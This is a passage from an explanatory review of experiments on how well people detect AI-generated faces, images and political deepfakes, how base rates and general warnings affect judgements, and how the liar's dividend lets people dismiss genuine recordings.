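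This makes some published gains hard to interpret. *Six features can help you spot AI-generated faces* (Macdonald, 2026, Scientific American) reports that training on the right visual cues nearly doubled people's accuracy at spotting AI faces. A score can nearly double only if it starts at around 50% or lower, so the figure probably refers to the share of fakes caught. If so, it doesn't show how many real faces people began to reject.

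Some ways of teaching people to spot synthetic images work better than others. Bray and colleagues (2023) gave people written lists of visual signs, with no examples or feedback, and found no significant improvement. Geissler and colleagues (2026) compared five kinds of lesson on pictures from diffusion models and found that pointing out typical faults worked best. Both findings come from Kamali and colleagues' review. Seeing several malformed hands seems to be much more useful than reading that AI gets hands wrong.

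Inoculation uses a short text or a game to show people a weakened example of a manipulative trick and explain how it works before they meet it for real. Kamali and colleagues cite research suggesting that this can build resistance to later misinformation. But resisting a misleading message is different from telling synthetic images from real ones, which d′ measures. A person could learn to distrust an inflammatory post without getting better at recognizing that its picture is synthetic, and could come to distrust honest posts too.

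The benefits of training may not last. The analysts took their second test straight after the talk, so the experiment didn't measure what they would remember a month later. Facebook's tips for spotting false news improved Americans' judgement of headlines by 26.5%, but the effect faded, and the tips didn't help people who rarely used social media. Visual lessons also go out of date as generators improve, and the 2024 talk used examples from Midjourney, Adobe Firefly and Stable Diffusion.

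Asking several people may also help. If, hypothetically, 11 people each had a 65% chance of judging a picture correctly and made their mistakes independently, the majority would be right about 85% of the time. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May* (2026) studies r/RealOrAI, a Reddit community whose members judge pictures and videos together, and reaches a cautiously hopeful conclusion "for now". Members can also point out details to one another, which a simple vote doesn't allow.

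A majority vote strengthens whichever way the group already leans, so it fails when the same fake fools most people. If each of the 11 had a 25% chance of catching a fake, as with the hardest videos in *DF26*, the majority would catch it only about 3% of the time.

### What the tests leave out

Participants in these experiments know that they are looking for fakes. Tan and colleagues told theirs in advance that some pictures might be AI-generated, and even Cooke and colleagues, who imitated a feed, first explained what synthetic media was. Someone glancing at a picture of a flooded street isn't asking whether it is real, and will probably miss some fakes that she would have caught in an experiment. She will probably also accept more genuine pictures, so the experiments may overstate how often people judge real pictures to be fake.

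Half the items in most of these experiments are fake. The share in a feed or a court file is unknown but probably much lower, and the lower it is, the less likely a picture that people call fake is to be fake. At the rates Tan and colleagues measured, about 65% of the pictures people call fake are fake when half of all the pictures are. If only 5% were fake, 1,000 pictures would include 50 fakes, of which people would flag about 33, and 950 real ones, of which they would flag about 340. Fewer than one in ten of the flagged pictures would be fake. People might flag pictures less readily if they met fewer fakes, but they would then also miss more of the fakes.

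Pictures in laboratory tests come with no caption, no sender and no means of checking. Cooke and colleagues removed such clues deliberately, to measure how well people judge by sight alone. Outside the laboratory, the clues can expose a fake or make it more convincing. In December 2025, after a real but minor earthquake in England, somebody posted an AI-generated picture of a badly damaged railway bridge in Lancaster. The company that runs the tracks stopped trains until it had inspected the bridge, which delayed 32 services. The inspection settled whether the bridge was damaged, so nobody had to judge the picture by eye.

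Experiments also rarely cover the forgeries that matter most in personal disputes. Researchers mostly use fully generated scenes or unfamiliar faces, while a forger may change one detail in a real photograph of someone the viewer knows. Knowing the person could help, because a woman may notice that her brother's ear looks wrong or that he never owned the coat in the picture. But if she knows that the rest of the photograph is accurate, she could also be more likely to accept the false detail.

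## Why are some synthetic images believed and others not?

Viewers may doubt a picture because of a flaw in it or because of what they know about the person it shows. Researchers can partly separate these influences by presenting the same false story in different forms, or different stories in the same form.

### Noticing, believing and judging

Viewers can fail to notice that an image is synthetic, believe that the event it shows happened, or change their opinion of the person in it. Researchers sometimes call all three deception, but one can happen without the others. For example, a viewer who knows that software added the tears to Nekima Levy Armstrong's face may still suppose that she cried at some point that day, and one who thinks the picture is unaltered may not think less of her for crying.

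In *Beyond Credibility*, Weikmann, Egelhofer and Lecheler (2025) measured credibility, belief and opinion in one experiment. They showed 802 Austrian adults a Facebook post with a short video of Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission. One group saw a genuine interview about Christianity in Europe with an accurate caption. The other groups saw a caption claiming that she admitted welcoming only Christian refugees from Ukraine. One of these groups saw the caption with the unaltered interview, another with a cheapfake that spliced in sound from other interviews, and another with a deepfake that used a voice imitator and a lip-syncing app to make her appear to say it herself.

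Participants rated the post's credibility, how strongly they believed she wanted to favour Christian refugees, and her integrity, all on scales from 1 to 7.

| Version | Credibility of the post | Belief in the false claim | Her integrity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Genuine video and caption | 3.78 | 3.47 | 4.06 |
| Genuine video, false caption | 3.36 | 3.87 | 3.85 |
| Cheapfake | 3.28 | 4.25 | 3.75 |
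| Deepfake | 2.73 | 4.01 | 3.54 |

The paper gives the deepfake's credibility as 2.37, but the confidence intervals and overall average both fit 2.73, so the 3 and 7 were probably swapped.

The deepfake was the least credible version, yet people who saw it believed the false claim more than those who saw the genuine post, and they rated von der Leyen's integrity half a point lower. The cheapfake also increased belief in the claim. The false caption alone was nearly as credible as the genuine post, but its effects on belief and opinion were too small to rule out chance.

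Weikmann and colleagues suggest that people remember what they saw and heard but forget whether they trusted it. Such forgetting usually takes time, though, and most participants finished the survey in under ten minutes. Some may instead have reasoned that a forger would pick something close to the real views of the woman shown, especially since the news had reported discrimination against refugees at EU borders. The evidence for the false belief also comes from one question, which resembled an earlier question about what the post had said. Three other questions about EU refugee policy showed no effect.

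### Does seeing make a false story more believable?

People tend to trust video and pictures more than text because video and pictures resemble what people see directly. The communication researcher Shyam Sundar called this mental shortcut the realism heuristic in 2008. It implies that a false story should fool more people as a video than as text, if the video has no obvious faults.

Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2024), in *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video*, tested whether people could tell real political speeches from fabricated ones. They used 32 speeches attributed to Joe Biden and Donald Trump, half of them fake. In the first experiment, 501 people judged each speech as a transcript, a sound recording, a silent video or a video with sound. Participants knew that half were fake, and learned after each speech whether it was real.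 A later experiment with 1,006 people used more convincing fakes, with voices from software instead of an actor, and gave no answers until the end.

| Form of the speech | Correct, first experiment | Correct, more convincing fakes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Transcript | 57% | 58% |
| Silent video with subtitles | 69% | 62% |
| Sound only | 81% | 65% |
| Video with sound | 86% | 74% |

People judged most accurately when they could both see and hear the speaker, although the heuristic predicts that fakes would fool them most in that case. A mistake in the face, the voice or the timing between them can expose a fake video, while someone reading a transcript has to guess whether a president would say such a thing.

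People in these experiments were looking for fakes. In another experiment, Groh and colleagues asked 200 people only what came to mind after each speech. Participants voiced suspicion about 32.4% of the fake videos and 6% of the real ones, compared with 7.3% of fake transcripts and 4.8% of real ones. People again suspected fakes more often in video than in text, but they voiced no suspicion about roughly two-thirds of the fake videos.

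Another experiment gives the realism heuristic some support. The researchers took genuine footage of the presidents and replaced the sound with an actor reading the same words. When people only heard the clips, they identified the actor about 85% of the time and the real president 76% of the time. When they also saw the genuine footage, they identified the actor about 75% of the time and the president 84%. Their sensitivity (d′) was about 1.7 in both cases, so the footage made them more likely to answer "real" but no worse at telling the voices apart.

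### Why experiments on video and text disagree

In *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, Barari, Lucas and Munger (2025) studied whether people believed an invented scandal about Elizabeth Warren, a candidate in the Democratic presidential primary. In autumn 2020 they showed 5,724 Americans a Facebook-like feed of real stories about the primary candidates. Some feeds also contained the scandal as a deepfake video, an audio clip, a written headline or a skit by an impersonator. Others contained an ordinary attack advert or nothing extra.

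The video deceived 42% of the people who saw it, the audio 44% and the text 42%, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*. The video made opinions of Warren more negative, but not significantly more than the audio, the text or the attack advert did. If the six groups were equal in size, the experiment could have missed a difference of 4 or 5 percentage points between video and text, but it is unlikely to have missed a large one.

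*Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat* (Dan, 2025) reports an experiment with 2,085 people in which fake videos suggesting a sex, corruption or prejudice scandal damaged an innocent politician's reputation, affecting attitudes, emotions and voting intentions. Text-only fakes did not have this effect. It made no difference whether the video was a deepfake or a cheapfake.

Gillian Murphy and colleagues in Ireland asked an undergraduate with no special training to make the most convincing political deepfakes he could, then tested them on 443 people. *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters* (Hedrih, 2025) reports that 6% of participants falsely remembered an invented event after reading about it, compared with 14% after an audio or video deepfake and 25% after a better deepfake made with a paid service. The paid-for deepfake cut people's willingness to vote for Simon Harris, now Ireland's deputy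 prime minister, by 23%, and the audio version cut it by 31%, but fakes about the opposition leader Mary Lou McDonald had no effect on voting intentions.

The studies disagree partly because they measured different things. Groh and colleagues asked whether a speech was fabricated, so flaws in the video helped people answer. Barari and colleagues measured whether people believed in a scandal, and Dan measured its effect on a reputation. The studies also used different kinds of text. A transcript gives only the words of a speech, while a headline reports that something happened, and people routinely accept headlines without seeing any evidence.

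The targets differed too. Warren was a national figure, and many participants must already have had a view of her. According to Weikmann and colleagues, Dan's politician was fictitious, so the fake supplied most of what viewers knew about him. That may explain why video did so much damage. Readers may also have dismissed an unsupported allegation against a stranger, whereas a video seemed to show the misconduct. People could have interpreted even a headline about Warren to fit what they already thought.

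These comparisons don't settle how still pictures work. A picture of a man holding an envelope can't show that the envelope contains a bribe, so a caption has to make the accusation. Photographs seem to make captions more believable, even when they prove nothing. Groh and colleagues cite research in which uninformative photos led people to believe false claims and to think they knew more than they did. Weikmann and colleagues cite work in which even a badly doctored photograph led people to misremember events. A synthetic image might therefore strengthen a false claim even if close inspection would reveal it as fake.

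### Faces that look more human than real ones

A portrait of a stranger comes with almost no story, so anything that makes it more believable must come from the picture itself. Sophie Nightingale and Hany Farid reported in 2022 that people could not tell StyleGAN2 faces from photographs. Miller, Steward and colleagues (2023), in *AI Hyperrealism*, reanalysed the 2022 data and found that White AI faces passed as human more often than real White faces did, but found no such difference for faces of other races.

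Miller and colleagues repeated the test with the same White faces and 124 new White American participants. People again judged the AI faces human more often than the real ones. Their d′ was −0.49, so they could tell the two kinds of face apart but labelled them the wrong way round.

The researchers start from the idea that people compare each face with an average face. Typical faces are close to that average, and distinctive ones are further from it. A generator learns the most common patterns in its training pictures, so it tends to produce typical faces. About 69% of the faces StyleGAN2 was trained on were White, which could explain why only its White faces had an advantage.

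To test this, 610 people rated the faces on qualities such as attractiveness and memorability, without knowing that any were artificial. They rated the AI faces as more average, familiar and attractive, and less memorable. Viewers in the earlier test had taken familiar, well-proportioned and forgettable faces for human, although these qualities were more common in the AI faces. They correctly treated attractiveness as a sign that a face was artificial, but their other mistakes outweighed this. A program given only the 610 people's ratings told the AI faces from the human ones with 94% accuracy, so people could see the differences, but the earlier viewers had misread them. The viewers who misjudged the most AI faces were also the most confident.

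Later experiments used newer generators, which are diffusion models. The table shows how often people judged each kind of face to be real.

| Experiment | Generator | AI faces judged real | Real faces judged real |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nightingale and Farid, White faces | StyleGAN2 | 69.5% | 52.2% |
| Nightingale and Farid, other faces | StyleGAN2 | 50.5% | 51.3% |
| Miller and colleagues, White faces | StyleGAN2 | 65.9% | 51.1% |
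| Kramer and colleagues, mixed | ChatGPT with DALL·E | 80% | 62% |
| Ivory and colleagues, mixed | Adobe Firefly | 43% | 74% |

Kramer, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs*, found an effect as strong as the original one, this time with faces of several ethnicities. They gave ChatGPT a real photograph and asked for a fictional person in a matching setting, then adjusted the colour, contrast and blur to resemble the photograph. They also made pictures of celebrities, and viewers could not tell those from real photographs either, so knowing what a famous person looks like gave little protection.

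Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026), in *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, found the opposite. Their 172 participants saw each face for under three seconds and still judged the real faces to be real far more often than the synthetic ones. Both teams used diffusion models and took their real faces from the same collection, so the type of generator doesn't explain the conflicting results. Ivory's participants had first studied labelled examples, and Kramer's team had removed differences in image quality that might otherwise have exposed the fakes.

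Averageness may not be the full explanation either. Participants in the Firefly experiment rated the synthetic faces slightly more distinctive than the real ones, which fits Miller and colleagues' account of why these faces had no advantage. But a software measure of how closely each face resembled the others did not predict how accurately people classified it. Ivory and colleagues also cite recent evidence that averageness does not reliably predict whether a generated face looks real.

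In *Interpretation of AI-Generated vs. Human-Made Images*, participants rated AI images at 3.58 out of 5 for realism and human-made ones at 4.22, so the advantage of generated faces does not extend to AI images in general. A typical-looking generated face can seem more real because viewers do not expect a stranger to look any particular way, but a generated image of a flooded street has to match a real street that somebody may know.

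### The story around the picture

Viewers are good at rejecting fakes of events that seem unlikely. In Barari and colleagues' second experiment, people sorted real news videos from deepfakes. 21% identified a deepfake of Hillary Clinton making an unremarkable point about her opponent's tax plan, while 89% identified one of Trump announcing his resignation before the election. The clips also differed in quality and setting, so plausibility may not explain the whole gap.

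Political loyalty affected judgements of genuine videos more than judgements of fakes. Half the Republicans believed real leaked footage that appeared to show Barack Obama hinting at a deal with Russia's president, compared with 20% of Democrats. Similarly, 81% of Republicans and 58% of Democrats believed a real clip of Trump urging caution over COVID-19. A genuine video has no forger's mistakes to find, so viewers may judge it by whether the scene fits their view of the person.

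The evidence is less consistent on whether people more readily believe fakes that match their opinions. Weikmann and colleagues cite two earlier experiments in which people did. In their own study, participants who opposed immigration did not find the von der Leyen posts more credible. But those who opposed it more strongly rated her lower after seeing the deepfake, in which she welcomed refugees. This last result came from an unplanned analysis, so it is weaker evidence than the study's main results.

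In experiments, the source of a picture seems to matter less than one might expect. Americans are generally good at telling high-quality publishers from poor ones, according to research that Groh and colleagues cite. Yet making the source more prominent did not help people identify manipulated images or invented news stories, and results for false headlines were mixed. These studies concern publishers, so they offer little evidence about pictures from a friend, whom the viewer may trust far more than any newspaper, or from an official account such as the White House's.

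Repeating a false claim can make it feel true because familiar statements are easier to process. Groh and colleagues cite work in which people came to believe claims they had previously known to be false, with photographs contributing to the effect. People can see the same picture many times as it spreads through a feed, but most deepfake experiments show each fake once.

### Damage to someone whom viewers don't think guilty

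Repetition had a different effect in *Radical Right-Wing Political Deepfakes Can Successfully Delegitimize Targeted Political Actors* (2026), an experiment by Michael Hameleers and colleagues. They surveyed over 3,000 American and Dutch adults three times within a week in 2021. In the American deepfake, Representative Nancy Pelosi seemed to sympathise with the rioters who had entered the Capitol. In the Dutch one, the moderate politician Sybrand Buma seemed to give an extreme anti-immigrant speech.

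Petrova (2026) reports in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* that viewers found deepfakes of two politicians far less believable than genuine speeches but still thought worse of both. Americans who saw the Pelosi video twice lowered their opinion of her further but did not find the video any more believable. Opinions fell most among people who had supported the politician shown. Views on the riot did not change, and the damage to the politicians' reputations had largely faded by the end of the week.

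Some of this damage could come from leftover doubt. Suppose, with invented figures, that a supporter rates Pelosi 6 out of 7 and would lower that to 2 if the clip were real. If he thinks there is a 15% chance that it is, a fair compromise is:

0.85 × 6 + 0.15 × 2 = 5.4

An opponent who rates her 2, and would lower that to 1 if sure the clip was real, moves only to 1.85. This would explain why supporters changed most. But a fact-check shown after the clip made people less likely to believe it and didn't restore the politicians' reputations. If partial belief in the clip were the whole cause, reducing that belief should have restored some of their reputation. The unpleasant scene probably left an impression too.

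Dan's fact-checks, by contrast, reduced the harm to the politician in her study and in some cases eliminated it. One possible reason for the difference is that viewers of the Pelosi and Buma clips already knew they were fake, so they learned little from a correction. Another is that a fact-check can remove an accusation by showing that a corrupt deal never happened, whereas an ugly speech may leave a bad feeling even when everyone knows an actor voiced it.

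Christopher Lucas, one of Barari's co-authors, argues that the more scandalous a deepfake is, the less credible it becomes, and so the less able it is to cause a scandal. This assumes that a fake must be believed to do damage, but the Pelosi and Buma results suggest that an outrageous fake can do some harm without being believed, at least for a few days. Both clips had minor visual flaws and used voice actors, so we can't infer from them what a flawless version would do.

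### How much lies in the picture?

The relative importance of the recording, the story and the person it is about depends on what viewers are asked. When Groh and colleagues asked whether a speech was fake, people scored 7 points above guessing from the words alone, and the picture and sound added another 29. When Barari and colleagues tested belief in a scandal, changing the form of the story changed belief by only 2 points. In Murphy's experiment, who the story was about mattered more, and similar fakes hurt one politician but not another.

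Picture quality still matters up to a point. The paid-for deepfake in Ireland produced more false memories than the cheaper ones, and visible faults give viewers a reason to check. Once the faults are gone, improving the picture further can do little, and viewers can only judge whether the story is plausible. This favors forgers who make modest claims. Most people would look for other reports before accepting a picture of a president resigning, but they have little reason to check a picture of a dented bumper or a damp ceiling.

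## Does knowing about deepfakes change what people believe?

People who know how easily software can forge a picture of a dented bumper have a reason to question such pictures. That knowledge could help them reject fakes, but it could also make them doubt genuine pictures.

### How much people know, and how well they think they can judge

Tarre (2026) reports in *Britons no better than Americans at spotting deepfakes* that 74% of 1,000 British adults aged 18 to 64 knew the term "deepfake". The pollster Kantar ran the survey for Veriff, which sells identity checks and so has a commercial interest in the subject.

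Many people also think they see deepfakes often. In 2024, 43% of Britons aged 16 and over said they had seen at least one in the past six months, according to Ofcom's *A deep dive into deepfakes that demean, defraud and disinform* (2024). In a March 2026 survey by the consumer group Which?, half of the social media users thought they saw a deepfake video at least once a day, according to Rayo's *Realistic deepfakes leave people at the ‘mercy of scammers’*. These answers leave out every fake that fooled the viewer and include genuine videos that the viewer took for fakes.

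Two 2025 surveys of how confident Americans are that they can spot AI-generated content are probably closer than their headlines suggest. In June, Pew Research Center surveyed 5,023 American adults for *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*. Some 53% were not confident that they could tell whether AI or a person had made something, according to MarketingProfs' *More Concerned Than Excited*, and only 12% were confident, according to Search Engine Journal's *Pew*. A few weeks later, Verasight's *Most Americans feel able to spot AI-generated content* put the confident share at 57%, made up of 41% who chose "somewhat confident" and 16% who chose "very confident". The third of Pew's respondents who fall in neither group presumably gave an answer similar to "somewhat confident".

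People's confidence that they can spot deepfakes only weakly predicts how well they do it. In the Kantar survey, 44% of Britons said they could spot deepfakes, and nearly 29% of those people did worse than chance when tested. The figure for everyone else must have been about 34%, since it was 32% for the whole sample. In the Which? survey, 8% of 514 adults misjudged every video and another 21% got only one right, according to The Independent's *Most people cannot spot AI deepfakes in scam test, survey finds* (2026). Clark and Lewandowsky cite research in which people overrated their ability to tell real videos from fake ones. People may judge their own accuracy better one picture at a time, since Tan and colleagues found that accuracy rose with confidence in their test of evidence photographs.

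### Why the share of fakes matters more than the viewer's eye

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a viewer thinks 60% of fakes and 40% of real photographs are fake. She looks at 1,000 pictures, of which 20 are fake. Of the 980 real ones, 588 look real to her, and so do 8 of the fakes. So 588 of the 596 pictures that look real to her are real, or about 98.7%. If 300 of the 1,000 pictures were fake, 420 real ones and 120 fakes would look real to her, and only about 78% of the pictures that looked real would be real.

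| Chance that a picture is real | 2% of pictures are fake | 30% of pictures are fake |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before she looks | 98% | 70% |
| It looks real to her | 98.7% | 78% |
| It looks fake to her | 97% | 61% |

Whether 2% or 30% of pictures are fake, looking at one raises or lowers the chance that it is real by less than ten percentage points. The share of fakes has a much larger effect. When a picture looks real to the viewer, the odds that it is real rise by a factor of 0.60/0.40, or 1.5. When the share of fakes grows from 2% to 30%, the odds that a picture is real fall from 49 to 1 to about 2.3 to 1, a factor of 21.

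Being better at telling real pictures from fake ones would help more. Participants in Kim and colleagues' portrait experiment did this unusually well. If 30% of pictures were fake, a picture that looked real to a viewer as accurate as they were would still be real 93% of the time.

Nobody knows the true share of fakes, which must differ between a family album and an anonymous account, so people have to guess, and a bad guess can seriously mislead them. If 2% of pictures are fake but a viewer believes 30% are, she will give a genuine photograph that looks odd to her a 61% chance of being real, when the right figure is 97%. The Which? respondents who thought they saw a deepfake every day may have been describing a small share. One fake among 300 posts is a third of one percent, though the fake may be the post they remember.

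### What general warnings do

A general warning about deepfakes can make viewers think fakes are more common, but it doesn't help them judge a particular picture, so it should make them doubt real and fake recordings alike.

Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow ran two experiments in 2020 for *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes* (2022). In the first, they filmed an actor playing a politician who wanted doctors to try essential oils on cancer patients before conventional medicine. They also made a deepfake of the same speech with a face swap. Some of the 1,396 participants saw the real video and others saw the deepfake. Half of each group also saw a warning above the clip that computers can now make people appear to say things they never said. Everyone then rated their agreement that the clip was a deepfake, from −3 (strongly disagree) to +3 (strongly agree).

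The warning raised the average suspicion rating by 0.5 points for the deepfake and by 0.73 points for the real video. The difference could be due to chance, but a useful warning would have raised suspicion of the deepfake more. Participants who saw no warning couldn't tell the two versions apart either.

The second experiment used genuine footage from 2002 of Mitt Romney promising to protect a woman's right to choose an abortion. All 1,925 participants knew that he was a Republican, so the promise was likely to surprise them. The warning increased the share who thought the video was a deepfake from 24.2% to 34.6%. It also reduced by 14.1 percentage points the share who agreed that Romney had ever supported access to abortion, so a true statement about deepfakes left people less well informed about his record.

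Both clips showed a politician taking a position that sounded unlikely, and the warning appeared directly above the video, so viewers could easily have taken it as a comment on that clip. A news report about deepfakes read a week earlier may have much less effect. Ternovski and colleagues' results also fit Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick's 2020 conclusion that deepfakes make viewers more uncertain.

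In 2023, Clark and Lewandowsky tested a milder warning, "Please be aware of the existence of deepfake videos", with the video in which the invented official John Carter confesses to taking a bribe. Participants rated Carter's guilt on a scale from −3 to +3. Among those who saw the genuine recording, the average rating fell from 2.18 without the warning to 1.49 with it. Among those who saw the deepfake, it fell from 2.14 to 0.73. The warning had no significant effect on whether people thought the video was fake.

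The larger drop for the deepfake suggests that the warning might have helped people a little. However, each group had only about 40 people, and the researchers found no reliable sign that warnings worked differently on the fake and the genuine recording. They recommend avoiding generic warnings. *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, published in August 2026, reviews the wider research and also concludes that general warnings do little or nothing to help people detect deepfakes and often reduce trust in all content.

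More specific advice seems to avoid this problem. In *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (2025), an experiment with still images, short tips about particular visual flaws helped people tell fakes from real images without making them more suspicious of the real ones. Participants saw the tips only once, so the researchers don't know whether repeating them would make people more suspicious.

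### The liar's dividend

The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron introduced the term "liar's dividend" in a 2019 article on deepfakes. *Deepfakes, Elections, and Shrinking the Liar's Dividend* (Goldstein and Lohn, 2024) explains their argument that people become more willing to believe real content is AI-generated as they learn how realistic deepfakes are. Teaching the public about fakes therefore also helps people who lie about genuine recordings. Before deepfakes, someone caught on video could hardly deny that the event happened, and usually had to apologise.

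The more often people in genuine videos claim to be victims of a deepfake, the less a denial should sway a reasonable viewer. Suppose that 10 of every 100 scandal videos are fake, that everyone shown in a fake denies it, and that a quarter of the people in the 90 genuine videos falsely claim that theirs are fake too. That makes 10 true denials and about 22 false ones, so a video that its subject has denied has a 31% chance of being fake. If nine in ten of the people in genuine videos lied, there would be 81 false denials, and the chance would be only 11%. If 1% of the videos were fake and a quarter of the people in genuine ones lied, it would be about 4%. A false denial is therefore most convincing when viewers think that fakes are common and lies about them are rare, and it should become less convincing as more people try it.

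A candidate who falsely calls real evidence a deepfake can also be hurt by getting caught. Goldstein and Lohn point out that the candidate can reduce this risk by letting a supporter make the claim, or by saying vaguely that nobody knows what to trust. But people may pay less attention to a supporter, and may not believe an anonymous account at all.

### Testing denials against text and video

Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) were the first to test the idea experimentally, in *The Liar's Dividend*. They ran five online experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Each participant learned about a real insensitive or embarrassing remark by one of four former politicians, two from each main party. Most read about the remark, and 3,467 watched a video of it.

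The researchers then wrote replies for the politician and showed one to each participant, except for a comparison group that saw none. Some replies sowed doubt by suggesting that nobody can know what is true any more. These copied real statements, such as Syrian president Bashar al-Assad's response to an Amnesty International report, "You can forge anything these days". Other replies blamed the politician's opponents for spreading a falsehood. Participants then rated whether they would support, defend, vote for and donate to the politician, and the researchers combined the answers into one score.

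The table shows how much each reply raised that score above the comparison group's, in standard deviations.

| Reply | Text, February 2021 | Text, November 2022 | Text, four experiments combined | Video, February 2021 | Video, November 2022 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sowing doubt | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.17 | No significant effect | No significant effect |
| Blaming opponents | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.21 | No significant effect | 0.14 |

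An effect of 0.2 is modest, but it came from a single short statement. In the first experiment, 44% of people who read about the scandal and saw no reply opposed the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who read a denial. Denials also raised support in both parties. Blaming opponents raised it by 0.28 standard deviations among members of the politician's own party and by 0.17 among supporters of the other.

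Schiff and colleagues expected denials to work by making people doubt the story, but the evidence is mixed. In their last experiment, 44% of people who saw no reply believed the politician had made the remark, compared with 36% after a reply that raised doubt and 35% after one that blamed opponents. In earlier experiments, where the question about belief was vaguer, replies mostly made no significant difference. Some participants may have rewarded the politician for standing up to the press, whether or not they believed the denial.

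A claim of misinformation may also be little better than an ordinary denial. In the third experiment, which compared replies to a written report, the claim raised support by 0.10 standard deviations more than an apology did, but only 0.06 more than a flat denial that did not mention misinformation, a difference that could be due to chance. Politicians could deny reports before deepfakes existed, so public awareness of fakes may add little to the benefit. Denials did not lower trust in the media compared with saying nothing.

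Politicians who claimed that a video was a deepfake mostly failed. Viewers may have trusted the footage more than a written account, but the politicians' replies also differed. A politician answering a written report only had to call the story false, while one answering a video had to claim that somebody had made a deepfake, which is a bolder accusation.

The exception came in November 2022, when blaming opponents did help against video. Only 8% of participants that time had never heard of deepfakes, compared with 22% in February 2021. Greater public awareness might explain the change, but so might the midterm elections just before the experiment or the researchers' use of a different company to recruit participants. The researchers suggest in Brookings' *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes and actual deepfakes* that falsely calling a video fake may work better as awareness grows.

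### Does video still withstand a denial?

Schiff and colleagues finished their experiments before image and video generators became widely available. In *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, Grohmann, Halle and Appel studied the same question in early 2024 with 182 people recruited in Germany, most of them students.

Participants watched genuine footage of one of two American state politicians, Dade Phelan of Texas or Robin Comey of Connecticut, slurring their words and pausing often. The researchers asked them to imagine finding the clip on social media with a claim that the speaker was drunk. Participants then read a statement, supplied by the researchers, in which the politician either called the video a deepfake or apologised. They rated the politician's leadership ability and whether the video was technically manipulated, each from 1 to 7. On the manipulation scale,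 4 meant "undecided".

| Politician and statement | Leadership ability | Video judged manipulated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Phelan, deepfake claim | 4.39 | 5.21 |
| Phelan, apology | 2.97 | 4.09 |
| Comey, deepfake claim | 4.07 | 4.12 |
| Comey, apology | 3.01 | 3.32 |

Leadership ratings were about one standard deviation higher after the deepfake claim than after an apology, roughly ten times the advantage that Schiff and colleagues found with written reports. But an apology for being drunk at work is also a confession, which probably lowered the ratings by itself. The experiment had no group that saw no statement, so it can't show how much of the difference came from the lie and how much from the confession. Grohmann and colleagues' analysis suggests that greater suspicion of the video accounted for only 0.20 of the 1.22-point difference, or about a sixth.

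Participants also didn't know either politician and couldn't vote for them, so party loyalty couldn't affect their answers as it might in a real scandal.

The results on suspicion are more worrying than those on leadership. The claim made people more inclined to think that genuine footage was manipulated, by about a point for Phelan and 0.8 points for Comey. Even those who read Phelan's apology were undecided on average, although he had apparently admitted what the video showed. Clark and Lewandowsky similarly found that a false "deepfake" label lowered guilt ratings for a genuine confession, though their label seemed to come from a platform rather than the accused man.

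The 2021 finding that denials don't discredit video therefore looks less secure, but these experiments don't overturn it. Unlike Schiff and colleagues' study, neither compared an accused person's denial with silence. Repeating that comparison with video now, when most viewers have seen convincing fakes, would be a much better test.

### Genuine recordings that people called fake

In Sudan's civil war, supporters of the army spread a rumour that Hmedti, leader of the rival Rapid Support Forces, was dead. When footage showed him alive, they said it showed a twin, a humanoid robot or an AI-made likeness. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) reports that prominent politicians repeated the story even though deepfake detection had not supported it. The Sudanese organisation Beam Reports later surveyed 378 people who had seen a video of him after the rumour began. Of these, 52.6% believed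 the video was real, and the rest distrusted it or were unsure. Many people may have wanted the rumour to be true, since a third of those surveyed said the news of his death had made them happy.

People also make mistakes without such a motive. In 2021 police in Pennsylvania accused a woman of making a deepfake of high school cheerleaders vaping, to get them thrown off the team. Forensic experts found no evidence of manipulation, and prosecutors later admitted they could not prove the claim. The officer who arrested her said he had relied on his "naked eye", according to Ternovski and colleagues.

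People can also dismiss still photographs as fake without mentioning AI. When pictures of police violence in Catalonia circulated in 2017, Spain's foreign minister, Alfonso Dastis, said he had seen fake photos dating back to 2012 and asked for patience. Schiff and colleagues cite this as an example of sowing doubt. Even if some old pictures were circulating, they had no bearing on the genuine ones, but his statement made it easy to lump the two together.

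In January 2021, some of Donald Trump's supporters suggested that a video in which he conceded the election was a deepfake, though he had posted it himself. The encyclopedia article *Liar's dividend*, citing The New York Times, reports that AI-made videos became so common during the 2026 war in Iran that people also mistook real ones for AI, including one from Israel's prime minister. These cases show that people reject real recordings, sometimes with serious consequences, but nobody has counted how often.

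### Healthy caution and general distrust

Doubt is useful if it leads people to check what they see, but often it doesn't. In a survey of 2,000 people in Britain and the United States in early 2026, almost half said that AI content made them doubt "almost everything" online, according to SecurityBrief UK's *AI deepfakes trigger 'Great Trust Recession' online* (2026). The company behind the survey, iProov, sells identity checks, and a single question with sweeping wording probably overstates how much people doubt in practice. Veriff (2026) found that 22% of Britons don't try to verify suspicious content, compared with 8% of Brazilians.

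Someone who doubts everything without checking may fall back on what they already believe. This suspicion might protect people mainly from fakes they dislike, while giving them an excuse to reject genuine pictures they also dislike.

Outside information can limit the benefit of lying. In one of Schiff and colleagues' experiments, the support a politician gained by claiming misinformation disappeared among participants who also read a fact-check rejecting the claim. However, the gain without the fact-check was only 0.08 standard deviations and barely significant, so there was little to remove. Goldstein and Lohn recommend that journalists explain the liar's dividend before an election instead of waiting for a false claim, and that people learn to compare a recording with reliable sources. They also warn news organisations that publishing one fake by mistake would help the next person who falsely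 calls their footage AI-generated.

These remedies suit public events, which usually have other witnesses and reporters who will look for them. A tenant who photographs mould on a bedroom wall may have neither. If the landlord repaints the wall and says that AI made the picture, the image file may be the only evidence the tenant has left.

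## Can software, watermarks or origin records settle whether an image is real?

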